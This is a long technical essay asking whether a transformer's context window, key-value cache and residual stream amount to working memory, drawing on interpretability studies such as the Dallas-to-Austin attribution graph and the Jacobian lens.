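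Writing to a context window differs from writing to computer memory. A program that tracks who has Ana's key can store "Ana" at one address, then overwrite it with "Ben" and later with "Cara", so that only the current holder remains. A transformer can only add tokens at the end of the window. It can write "Cara has the key now", but "Ana has the key" stays where it was, and every later forward pass can attend to it. A model may output a request for the software to delete something, but it cannot itself change a word in the middle of the window.

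A processor also reads exactly what is at an address, however full the memory is, whereas attention returns a weighted mixture, and a model's performance often falls as its input grows. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models struggle to locate the last few items in a list, which is trivial for a program that can use addresses.

### A page in front of a reader

A more basic objection to calling the window any kind of memory is that when a model answers a question about a document, the document is still there. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, an older version of the company's guide, described the window as text that a model can "look back on and reference", as a reader does with a page. If Baddeley and Hitch had left the digits in front of their participants, they would have tested copying rather than short-term memory.

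The page comparison explains the experimental results well. GPT-2 predicted the second list almost perfectly whether the filler was 26 tokens long or 435, as a person would with the first list on the desk. Tokens in the window, like words on a page, stay there without rehearsal, so there is no maintenance process that researchers could stop while leaving the text in place. The comparison also fits the losses on long inputs, because someone with a thousand-page file will overlook some entries and confuse others even though every entry is still legible. A fall in accuracy with length therefore does not by itself demonstrate a memory limit.

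A person can reread a page with a question in mind, whereas a transformer processes a document before it reaches a question at the end. Later positions then attend to the keys and values stored during that first pass, which are more like a reader's notes than the page itself. These stored vectors can more reasonably be called memory than the tokens, which are still equivalent to the page, and that is a reason to examine the vectors separately.

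### The window as Cowan's activated memory

Cowan's account of working memory best answers the objection that the tokens in a context window are simply there, because it does not require a separate store. The window could correspond to his large background of activated memories, which are also simply there in an easily reached state, and the transformer's attention could correspond to his small focus of attention. At any moment, an attention head may give almost no weight to most of a million tokens, but a different query could bring any of them into use.

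The window only partly matches the background in Cowan's model, which consists of long-term memories whose activation fades unless something renews it. The text in a window comes from outside, may be entirely new to the model and does not fade. What the text activates from the model's training would be a closer counterpart, and that is in the vectors above the tokens. The window has an advantage over activated memories in that a sentence in it can record a new link, such as "Cara has the key". Norris questioned how Cowan's account could handle such links.

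Cowan's focus of attention fits less well, despite the shared word "attention". It holds three to five chunks. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, so 9,216 heads compute separate weights at every position, and each can put most of its weight on one token or spread it over thousands. The weights also only select information. Whatever a head retrieves goes into the residual stream, so an item "in focus" would have to be in that stream.

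Cowan's division between a large background and a small focus is still useful because it separates how much text is available to a model from how much it can work with at once. Wang and Sun found that larger models were better at resisting interference from outdated values, while the nominal length of the context window had no significant effect. Jain and Velingker found that, at the same length, models had more trouble checking whether neighbouring words were in alphabetical order than checking whether individual words contained particular strings of letters. They suspect that models represent individual words more reliably than relations between them.

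Someone who compares the window to a page can accept both findings, since a larger page does not improve a reader's ability to combine facts either. In Cowan's model, the window could serve as the easily accessible material in a working memory system. The window alone would not be working memory, because Cowan places the capacity limit in the focus of attention, and a transformer's window has no focus of its own.

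## The key-value cache

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods for language models, describes the KV cache as "a form of working memory by default". In the survey's terms, the cache becomes long-term memory only if software saves it and reloads it in a later session. One objection to calling the cache a memory is that software could delete it and recompute it from the text.

### What the model stores for each token

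Suppose the model is processing the token at position $i$. On entry to layer $l$, it scales the residual vector to a standard size, which gives $\bar{x}_i^{(l)}$, and multiplies the result by two matrices for each head that stores keys and values:

$$k_i^{(l)} = R_i\, W_K^{(l)}\, \bar{x}_i^{(l)}, \qquad v_i^{(l)} = W_V^{(l)}\, \bar{x}_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the rotation that encodes the position in many newer models. The software adds the key and value to the cache. The layer then changes the residual vector, and the next layer computes a new key and value from the changed vector, so the token "Cara" has a separate key and value in each layer. The software doesn't keep the query, which only position 16 uses. It normally discards the residual vector as well once the column is finished.

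Later positions can read a cache entry whenever their queries match its key, but they cannot change it, even if later text makes it out of date. Nothing happens to the entry between readings, which is a little like activity-silent storage in the brain.

The number of values the cache holds for each token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension},$$

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so it stores $2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 = 163{,}840$ numbers per token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, that is 327,680 bytes, about 328 kB. (Patel's 320 kilobytes is the same amount, counted in units of 1,024 bytes.) A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB of cache, although the text itself would fit in less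 than a megabyte.

Other designs need much more or much less memory per token. In the older Vicuna-7B, each of the 32 attention heads has its own keys and values, and *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates a larger cache per token than for the Llama model, which has ten times as many weights. Llama saves space by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one shorter vector, and its cache takes 70 kB per token according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). In the hybrid model Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers add keys and values for each token, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). The other 48 maintain a state of fixed size.

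| Model | Layers with a KV cache | KV heads per layer | Head dimension | Bytes per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 524,288 | 52.4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8 | 128 | 327,680 | 32.8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | All | One compressed vector for all heads | – | About 70,000 | 7.0 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 4 | 256 | 65,536 | 6.6 GB |

The size of a cache mostly reflects how efficient its design is, so gigabytes are a poor measure of what a model has in memory. This table therefore doesn't show that Vicuna holds eight times as much in memory as Qwen.

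### Results as well as words

In layer 1, the entry for "Cara" depends only on that token and its position, because no attention has taken place yet. From layer 2 upwards, it can include information from the 15 tokens before it. If the lower layers compute who holds the key, an entry in layer 41 can encode "Cara has the key now". A head at the question mark can then fetch that result in one step instead of following two handovers.

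The same words therefore get different entries after different text. *Fast Large Language Model Serving with Cached Knowledge Fusion* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an obstacle for companies that want to compute the cache for a passage once and reuse it in many prompts. If a model processes "Ben gives it to Cara" alone, it has no information about what "it" refers to. Placing the finished entries after the first two sentences doesn't help, because the model computed them without attending to those sentences.

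In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) studied prompts in which a decision depended on one field and traced what caused the decision in four families of models. The field's own keys and values accounted for less than 1% of it. While processing the prompt, the models had stored the conclusion in later cache entries, which Li calls notes. When Li edited only the field, the decision stayed the same unless the models reasoned in writing first.

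Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested whether later cache entries retain information from an earlier record after that record is hidden. They gave three models short histories in which a fact later changed. One history first listed Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien, and an update then named Andrew Stanton of Pixar as the creator. The researchers hid the old creator record and asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records. The models answered between 74% and 82% of 600 such questions correctly when the researchers kept the later entries, which the models had computed while the record was visible. Accuracy fell to between 33% and 60% when the researchers recomputed those entries with the record hidden.

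The drop apparently occurred because the recomputed entries lacked the link between the character and the old employer that the original entries contained. A change in token positions can't explain it, because every token kept its position. In a separate test, moving the existing entries to new positions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. In most cases, the right answer also still appeared in the remaining text.

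### Whether models prepare for later tokens

A model might compute "Cara has the key" because a question about it may come later, or only because it helps predict the next words. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls the first possibility pre-caching, in which the model does work at one position that is useless there but will help later. It calls the second breadcrumbs, in which the work that helps now happens to help later too.

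Ordinary training allows pre-caching, because an error on a late token also changes how the model processes earlier ones. The researchers compared ordinary training with a "myopic" form that prevents pre-caching. They found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but it became more important in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) favours the breadcrumbs explanation even in the newer Gemma 2. It used the model's residual vectors to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and found that pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that served the next token directly.

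Larger models do prepare for some later words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Those that planned had an internal feature for a coming word, such as "accountant", that caused them to write "an" rather than "a" before it. They often identified a rhyme before reaching it, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that information about future tokens faded quickly with distance in an artificial grammar but extended much further in models trained to find paths.

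However, finding information about a later word at some position does not prove that the model uses it from there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found representations compatible with a plan at the line break in many models. But when the researchers replaced activations to see which ones affected the later text, those at the line break mattered only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models, including Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights, kept relying on the last word before the break.

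Why a model computed a result matters less for memory than for planning. A cache entry that encodes Cara as the current holder can supply that fact later, even if the model computed it only to predict a full stop. But a model that leaves mostly breadcrumbs, which are results computed only for the current prediction, will often lack the result a later question needs and must then work it out from the stored words.

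### The argument that the cache is redundant

If someone deletes the entire cache after the third sentence, the software can rebuild it by running the 17 tokens through the model again. The tokens and the weights determine the entries in layer 1. Those entries and the residual vectors determine what enters layer 2, and so on through the last layer. Because the weights have not changed, the new cache is the same as the old one.

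*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* makes this argument formally, starting from the residual vectors. Once they are known, no uncertainty remains about the keys and values:

$$H\big(K^{(l)}, V^{(l)} \mid x^{(l)}\big) = 0.$$

The researchers tested six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. In every layer with full attention, the keys and values they rebuilt from the residual vectors were identical to the cached ones. They also had each model generate 30 tokens with a cache and 30 without one, recomputing the whole sequence at each step when there was no cache. Each model produced the same text both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

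The paper also proposes replacing the cache with one residual vector per token, which would take 5 kB instead of 136 kB for Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. This proposal is much less convincing than the paper's argument. The equations require the vector that enters each layer, and for 34 layers those vectors would take 170 kB, more than the cache. The vector that enters the first layer would be enough by itself only if the software ran the token through all the layers again.

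Software doesn't always reproduce the cache exactly either. Using a cache changes the order in which software adds values, and with 16-bit numbers this can slightly change the total. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache, for up to 128 tokens. The two runs always diverged at some point with 16-bit numbers, but produced the same tokens with 32-bit numbers. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* found no divergence at 16 bits, but it used a different number format and compared only 30 tokens. These rounding errors don't support calling the cache a memory, because they contain no information about who has Ana's key.

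### Determined by the text or ready to use

The argument is sound for a model with access to the entire text, but it proves only that the text determines the cache. The problem 17 × 24 also determines its answer, 408, but someone who has done the multiplication and keeps 408 in mind has something that a person who has only read the problem does not. The formula above doesn't capture this difference because it measures uncertainty, not the work needed to get from a problem to its answer. The difference matters here because Korbak and colleagues expect a working memory to store intermediate results.

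In a transformer, this work is the whole first phase of generation, in which every token passes through every layer. Software without a cache repeats it for each new token and gets the same intermediate results and, apart from rounding, the same answer. So researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the software kept "Cara has the key" or derived it again. To find out what the cache entries can do on their own, they have to remove the text and keep the entries.

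### When the text has gone and the entries remain

A sliding window creates this situation. Each position attends only to the latest $w$ positions, including its own, and the software drops older entries but doesn't recompute the ones it keeps. Information can then travel $w-1$ positions back in each layer, so after $L$ layers the final vector can depend on

$$L(w-1)+1$$

positions. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, give the same formula. With $w = 4$ and $L = 3$, it comes to 10.

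In the text about Ana's key, the last four tokens are "has the key?", which contain no name. The question mark at position 22 can read position 19 in layer 3. Position 19 could read "Cara" at position 16 in layer 2, and "Cara" could read position 13 in layer 1. The final vector can therefore depend on all ten tokens of "gives it to Cara. Who has the key?". If the software kept only the last four tokens and ran the model on them from scratch, the final vector could not depend on "Cara".

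The redundancy argument fails here if the software has discarded the old text. Someone who still had all 22 tokens could rebuild the cache by applying the same window rule. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* reports a different problem with sliding windows. On Gemma 3, its simple recomputation method reduced accuracy on a four-choice test from 49.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing. The paper attributes the drop to the method ignoring the window's rules for position and attention, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of losing text.

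DeLise and Cromelin compared the two procedures. Their rolling cache kept the original entries for the latest 512 positions, while the control processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch. In one condition, the secret code was still the oldest token in the window, but the phrase identifying it as the code had dropped out. Models with the rolling cache chose the right code an average of 95.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the controls. Both could attend to the code itself, so the entries computed earlier must have preserved something about its role.

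Muse Glimmer and Mistral could usually recover the code from later entries even after its own entries had gone, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights fell from 79% to 56% within a few positions. DeLise and Cromelin also ran a harder test, in which they told the models that the code would follow a particular marker and placed the marker and code up to 1,024 tokens after that instruction. They then added more filler until the code was 32 to 256 tokens past the edge.

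When fewer than 512 tokens separated the instruction from the marker, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With longer gaps, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The published designs of Muse Glimmer and Mistral both use sliding windows, so training may have taught them to pass information along, but they differ from the other models in many other ways. The researchers also had to restrict Muse Glimmer's cache artificially, because one in four of the model's layers normally attends to the full text.

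With 512 positions and 32 layers, the formula allows a reach of 16,353 tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the usable reach is only about one window, however many layers there are, because information is diluted as it passes from position to position. DeLise and Cromelin never placed the code more than about one and a half windows back in their tests, so their results don't contradict this. Even without dilution, information in a transformer moves up a layer each time it passes to another position and eventually runs out of layers, whereas a person can rehearse a phone number indefinitely.

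*MEMENTO* (2026) provides evidence from a more realistic task. It trains a model to divide its written reasoning into blocks and summarise each one. The software then hides the block, and the model continues from the summary. In one experiment, the researchers kept the text of each summary but recomputed its cache entries without access to the block. Accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems fell by 15 percentage points. The original entries must have contained useful information from the block that the summary's words left out. Microsoft describes this as an implicit second channel alongside the text.

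### Eviction and compression

Because caches take up so much space, engineers often limit their size. In eviction, the software gives each entry an importance score, such as the total attention it has received, and keeps only the $B$ highest-scoring entries. *KV-Rescue* (2026) notes that later steps cannot use an evicted entry unless the software recomputes it or retrieves it from elsewhere. The budget $B$ limits capacity, but engineers choose it and could raise it by buying more hardware. When the scores depend on the model's attention, the model indirectly influences what stays in the cache.

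Eviction is hard to do well because past attention does not reliably predict future use. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) found that many entries are useful only during one phase of generation, which suggests software can often drop them afterwards without much harm. *IndexMem* (2026) notes that tasks such as summarising depend on information spread over many tokens that each seem unimportant, so the losses from evicting them add up. In the key example, evicting "Ana" after the first handover should do little harm if the question is who holds the key now, but could make it impossible to say who had it first.

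*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* compared five eviction methods on two small models, keeping 32 to 384 of 512 entries. The output matched that of the full cache for only 5% to 28% of tokens, but a single different word can change the rest of a text without making it worse. Microsoft reports that MEMENTO reduces the peak size of the cache by a factor of two to three with only small losses of accuracy. Information about an evicted word may also remain in later entries, as it did with the secret codes, so removing the word's entry does not always remove its influence on the output.

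Compression keeps some information from every token in less space. DeepSeek-V3 does this with a matrix learned along with its other weights. IndexMem combines the entries it evicts into a fixed-size memory, whose older contents gradually fade as new ones arrive, whereas ordinary cached vectors don't decay. Compression can change the output even when it seems to preserve nearly everything. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* reports that halving the number of independent dimensions in the keys and values preserved more than 95% of a standard measure of the attention pattern's strength, but the output matched the original for only 15% of tokens.

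*Cartridges* departs furthest from ordinary reading. It builds a small cache for a long document in advance, using far more computation than one run over the text. Running the document through the model wouldn't reproduce that cache, so the redundancy argument doesn't apply in its usual form, even though all the facts may come from the document.

### Entries with no counterpart in the text

Researchers can also put information into the cache that was never in the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a Qwen model's activations for each of nine concepts, such as death and programming. They added one of these directions to the model's middle layers while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then stopped adding it, left the altered cache in place and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text of the conversation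 was the same as in the runs without an injection.

When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the model can easily fail to report what is in its cache. Under the most favourable of 24 prompts, the researchers could identify the injected concept from a late layer 89% of the time for death and almost always for programming, but never for cats or bread.

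The paper treats this as a limited form of introspection. That interpretation is open to doubt, because the injections also made the model more likely to answer "yes" to some confusing questions about other subjects, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Whether or not this was introspection, the stored vectors gave the model information about a concept that the conversation never mentioned, which is enough for the redundancy argument. If the software had deleted the cache and processed the same words again, that information would have been lost.

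## The residual stream at one position

The key-value cache keeps results from earlier positions, while the computation at the newest position takes place in the residual stream. In the text about Ana's key, the vector at the last question mark starts out representing little more than "?" and has to yield "Cara" after the last layer.

### A running sum

Each layer $l$ adds its attention output $a^{(l)}$ and its MLP output $m^{(l)}$ to the vector at a position. If that vector starts as $x^{(1)}$, then after all $L$ layers it is

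$$x^{(L+1)} = x^{(1)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\big).$$

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so a fact found in layer 3 is still present at layer 90 unless a layer in between subtracts it. Without the sum, each layer would receive only the previous layer's output, and the fact would survive only if every layer in between passed it on. Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream in 2021 as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

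*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* tested whether anything besides the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next. The researchers took the residual vectors from a run on one task and put them into a run on another. Whichever layer they did this at, the model then made exactly the same predictions as the run that supplied the vectors. This result applies to the vectors at all positions together. The vector above the question mark doesn't contain everything the model can use, because heads in higher layers can still copy information from earlier positions.

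### Reading, writing and erasing

A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, which picks out some directions and ignores the rest. An attention head often reads only 64 or 128 numbers from a vector of thousands. The layer writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Two heads that write in separate sets of directions do not interfere with each other's output, and a later layer can read from one set without the other. *Talking Heads* found channels of this kind in two language models, including one in GPT-2 that has only three dimensions.

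The weights indicate which layers can pass information directly to later ones. If layer 10 writes with the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and layer 40 reads with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ gives the strength of the connection, apart from a scaling step. If the product is zero, what layer 10 writes can affect layer 40 only through the layers in between.

A layer can only add to the stream, so it erases something by adding its negative. Suppose that $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction that encodes some fact. A component that reads $u \cdot x$ can write

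$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u,$$

after which $u \cdot x' = 0$. With $x = (3, 2)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, it reads 3, adds $(-3, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 2)$. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such "memory management" in the weights of real models. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read from.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for erasing in a running model. They gave the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 ten school mathematics problems and compared each layer's output with the vector already in the stream. An output at right angles to that vector adds something new, one in the same direction strengthens what is there, and one in the opposite direction removes some of it. After the first few layers, most layers in the lower half of the network removed content, while those in the upper half mostly strengthened it.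 The measure is crude because a layer that erases one thing and writes another registers only as erasing.

Content can also lose influence even when no layer erases it. Csordás and colleagues found that the vector grows rapidly from layer to layer, and the model scales it to a standard size before each part of a layer reads it. As the vector grows from length 10 to length 50, a contribution of length 1 goes from a tenth of the vector's length to a fiftieth.

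Because a layer can both erase and write, it can replace information in the residual stream. For example, it can remove "Ana" as the holder of the key and add "Ben", so that a higher layer reads only "Ben". A model cannot do this in the context window or the KV cache, where old entries stay unchanged.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a network represents, such as the text being about Texas. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a vector of 10,000 numbers could represent at most 10,000 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can exceed this limit by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This is called superposition. It causes interference, because a feature that is present makes others appear slightly present too.

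For example, a vector with two numbers can represent three features, each with a direction of length 1: Texas at $(1, 0)$, capital at $(0, 1)$ and poem at $(0.6, 0.8)$. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the vector.

| Features present | Vector | Texas reading | Capital reading | Poem reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Capital | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
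| Poem | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Texas and capital | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

When only one feature is present, a layer that ignores readings of 0.8 or less always identifies it correctly. But when Texas and capital are both present, the highest reading is for poem, which is absent. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. In an experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored additional features in overlapping directions.

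Interference also makes erasing less precise. If Texas and poem are both present, the vector is $(1.6, 0.8)$. Erasing everything in the Texas direction leaves $(0, 0.8)$. A layer then reads 0.8 for capital and only 0.64 for poem.

A large model has much more room. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.01 for $d = 10{,}000$. If $k$ such features are active at full strength, the noise in the reading of another feature is around

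$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

That is 0.1 for 100 active features and 0.5 for 2,500. Trained networks don't choose their directions at random, so these numbers are only a guide. They suggest that a residual vector has no fixed number of slots and gets less reliable as more features become active, as in resource theories of human visual memory.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced an intermediate result that a model never wrote down. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would first think of Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might also have worked out Texas first, or it might have learned to link Dallas and Austin directly.

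Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The researchers calculated which features raised the activity of which others on this prompt. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly by activating features specific to that word. The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model uses a direct route as well as the two-step one.

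The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Haiku normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became much weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Haiku's top answers were then Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%, both capitals of other states.

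They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" (78%), British Columbia "Victoria" (92%), China "Beijing" (66%), and the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople" (93%). Features for the places outside the United States had to be injected much more strongly, perhaps because they fit less well into a computation about states.

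These swaps are better evidence for two steps than the graph is. If Haiku had only learned to associate Dallas with Austin, replacing Texas with another state would not have produced that state's capital. The later step evidently works on whatever place the earlier step supplies, as a working memory would require.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The simplified diagram groups features by meaning, not position, so it doesn't show where Haiku computes "Texas". Haiku may compute it in the column above "Dallas" and copy it later through attention, or compute it in the last column. Either way, "Texas" exists only in the model's activations, because no token contains it.

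### A fixed number of layers

Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP, so a forward pass through $L$ layers contains at most $2L$ operations that can build on one another. That makes 192 for GPT-3 and 160 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Using more positions doesn't raise this limit, since information moving to a later position never returns to a lower layer. After the last layer, the model has to produce a token.

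This limits the longest chain of dependent steps, not how much material the model can take into account. Suppose several people swap keys 100 times. Following the swaps one by one takes at least 100 steps. But two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, so a model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in seven rounds. Each round may need several layers, and training may not produce this method.

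Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that recent models can make two-step and three-step inferences without written reasoning. Their two-step results improve smoothly when the prompt contains meaningless filler tokens or repeats the problem. Filler adds columns but no layers, so the improvement can't come from a longer chain. The extra columns may let the model do more work in parallel, and repeating the problem lets the model process its first words with the whole question already available. Redwood cautions that there is a small chance some of its results are too high, because a model may have written out reasoning that the service didn't return.

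Models may use much less depth than they have. Csordás and colleagues expected questions with more steps to involve higher layers, because a later step needs the result of an earlier one. But they found no relation between the average depth of the layers that influenced later predictions and either the number of steps in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem. In a simple arithmetic problem, the smaller Llama 3.1 used all the terms until about the middle of the network, whereas a step-by-step calculation would have used the later terms in higher layers.

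This counts against the idea that these Llama models work through long problems silently, one step per group of layers. It doesn't refute the Dallas result, which concerns one carefully chosen prompt in a different model. Two steps could also fit easily into the lower half of a network.

### What outlasts the forward pass

Once the software discards the residual vector, later positions can use only the token the model produced and the keys and values computed from the vector. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, the residual vector has 8,192 numbers, while the keys and values of one layer have 2,048 in total. Anything in directions that the key and value matrices ignore in every layer is lost. What the last layer adds is never turned into keys and values, so it can affect the rest of the text only through the choice of token.

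A poem in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how information from one position can affect a later prediction. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there but kept the text the same up to and including "like a starving". The probability of "rabbit" as the next word fell from 81% to 2%, and that of "habit" rose to 95%. Since the text had not changed, the effect of the suppression must have reached the prediction through the keys and values. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

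Much else in the vector seems to matter only for the next token. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the upper half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. But the upper layers were as important as the lower ones for the current prediction. They concluded that the upper half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the next token and does not compute results the model reuses.

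### A workspace or a passing state

The "Texas" features also fit well with the definition that Korbak and colleagues applied to written reasoning. The features hold an intermediate result that a later step uses, and replacing them with a different state changes the answer. Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024), in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, say that the stream can be considered a "cognitive workspace". The stream is the only one of the four candidates in which the network itself can replace an old value with a new one.

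But most of the stream's contents are not of this kind. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, models also represent the part of speech of the current word and the length of a line in characters. Anthropic reports that Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked its J-space, the small part of the stream made of directions that dispose the model to say particular words. The human brain likewise does a great deal of routine processing that psychologists don't call working memory. The term fits particular contents of the residual stream much better than the stream as a whole.

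The other objection is that the vector lasts for only one forward pass, which can take a fraction of a second, whereas a person can keep a phone number in mind while looking for a phone.

### Depth as time

One reply is that the delay can be measured in layers instead of seconds. Seconds are a poor measure for a machine, since the same model holds "Texas" for longer on a slow chip without remembering it any better. The order of operations is more relevant. If one layer writes "Texas" and another reads it 30 layers higher, the information has survived while the layers in between did other work. The functional test of temporary holding requires a delay, but the delay doesn't have to last several seconds.

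I find nothing wrong with this reply as far as holding is concerned, but layers differ from moments in other ways.

A person can repeat the same operation, for instance by rehearsing a number, but each transformer layer has its own weights and runs only once per position. If Haiku arrived at "Texas" only after the layers that supply state capitals, those layers could not use it at that position. *Verbalizable Representations* makes a related point about the brain, where shared information circulates through recurrent loops. In a transformer, it spreads in one direction within a single pass.

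More layers don't necessarily provide more of this kind of time either. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors in a deeper Qwen model from those in a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. The deeper model seems to divide much the same computation into smaller steps.

The number of layers is also fixed before the model receives the task. Someone following Ana's key can keep the current holder in mind through one handover after another, but a transformer can run through its layers again only by moving to another token.

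## The part of the residual stream a model can put into words

The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the residual stream with much that nobody would call working memory. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a method for distinguishing the two. They looked for what a model could put into words if asked, then tested whether the model also reasons with it. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated their key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

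### Global workspace theory

The idea came from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for instance for recognising faces or parsing sentences, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all of them, so that any of them can use it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) attribute the broadcasting to a network of neurons with long connections, which amplifies the selected information and keeps it active.

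Information is "conscious" in the narrow sense used here if a person can report it, reason with it and act on it. Gurnee and colleagues test only whether information is available to a model in this way, and they take no position on whether a model feels anything.

The theory overlaps with accounts of working memory. Someone who keeps a phone number in mind can say it, dial it or add up its digits, so several processors must have access to the same number. Like working memory, the workspace holds little at a time, and Dehaene and Naccache think people need conscious access to keep information active across a delay. But people are aware of many things they don't have to remember, and the experiment with the unseen square suggests that the brain can briefly hold information outside the workspace. Finding a workspace in a language model would therefore not settle whether the model has working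 memory, which also depends on whether the workspace holds anything over a delay.

### The Jacobian lens

Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes up through the remaining layers and, through attention, to later positions. At any position $t' \ge t$, the vector after the last layer then changes by about

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

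The fraction stands for a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$-th number of the final vector changes per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier vector.

These slopes differ from text to text. In a question about legs, the concept of a spider makes "8" more likely, while in a story about a cellar it might make "cobwebs" more likely. In either text, the model could also go on to mention the spider itself. To isolate this general tendency to say a word, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

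$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this one matrix in place of all the layers above $\ell$. It then applies the model's usual last steps, which are a rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns a vector into a score for each token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

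The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

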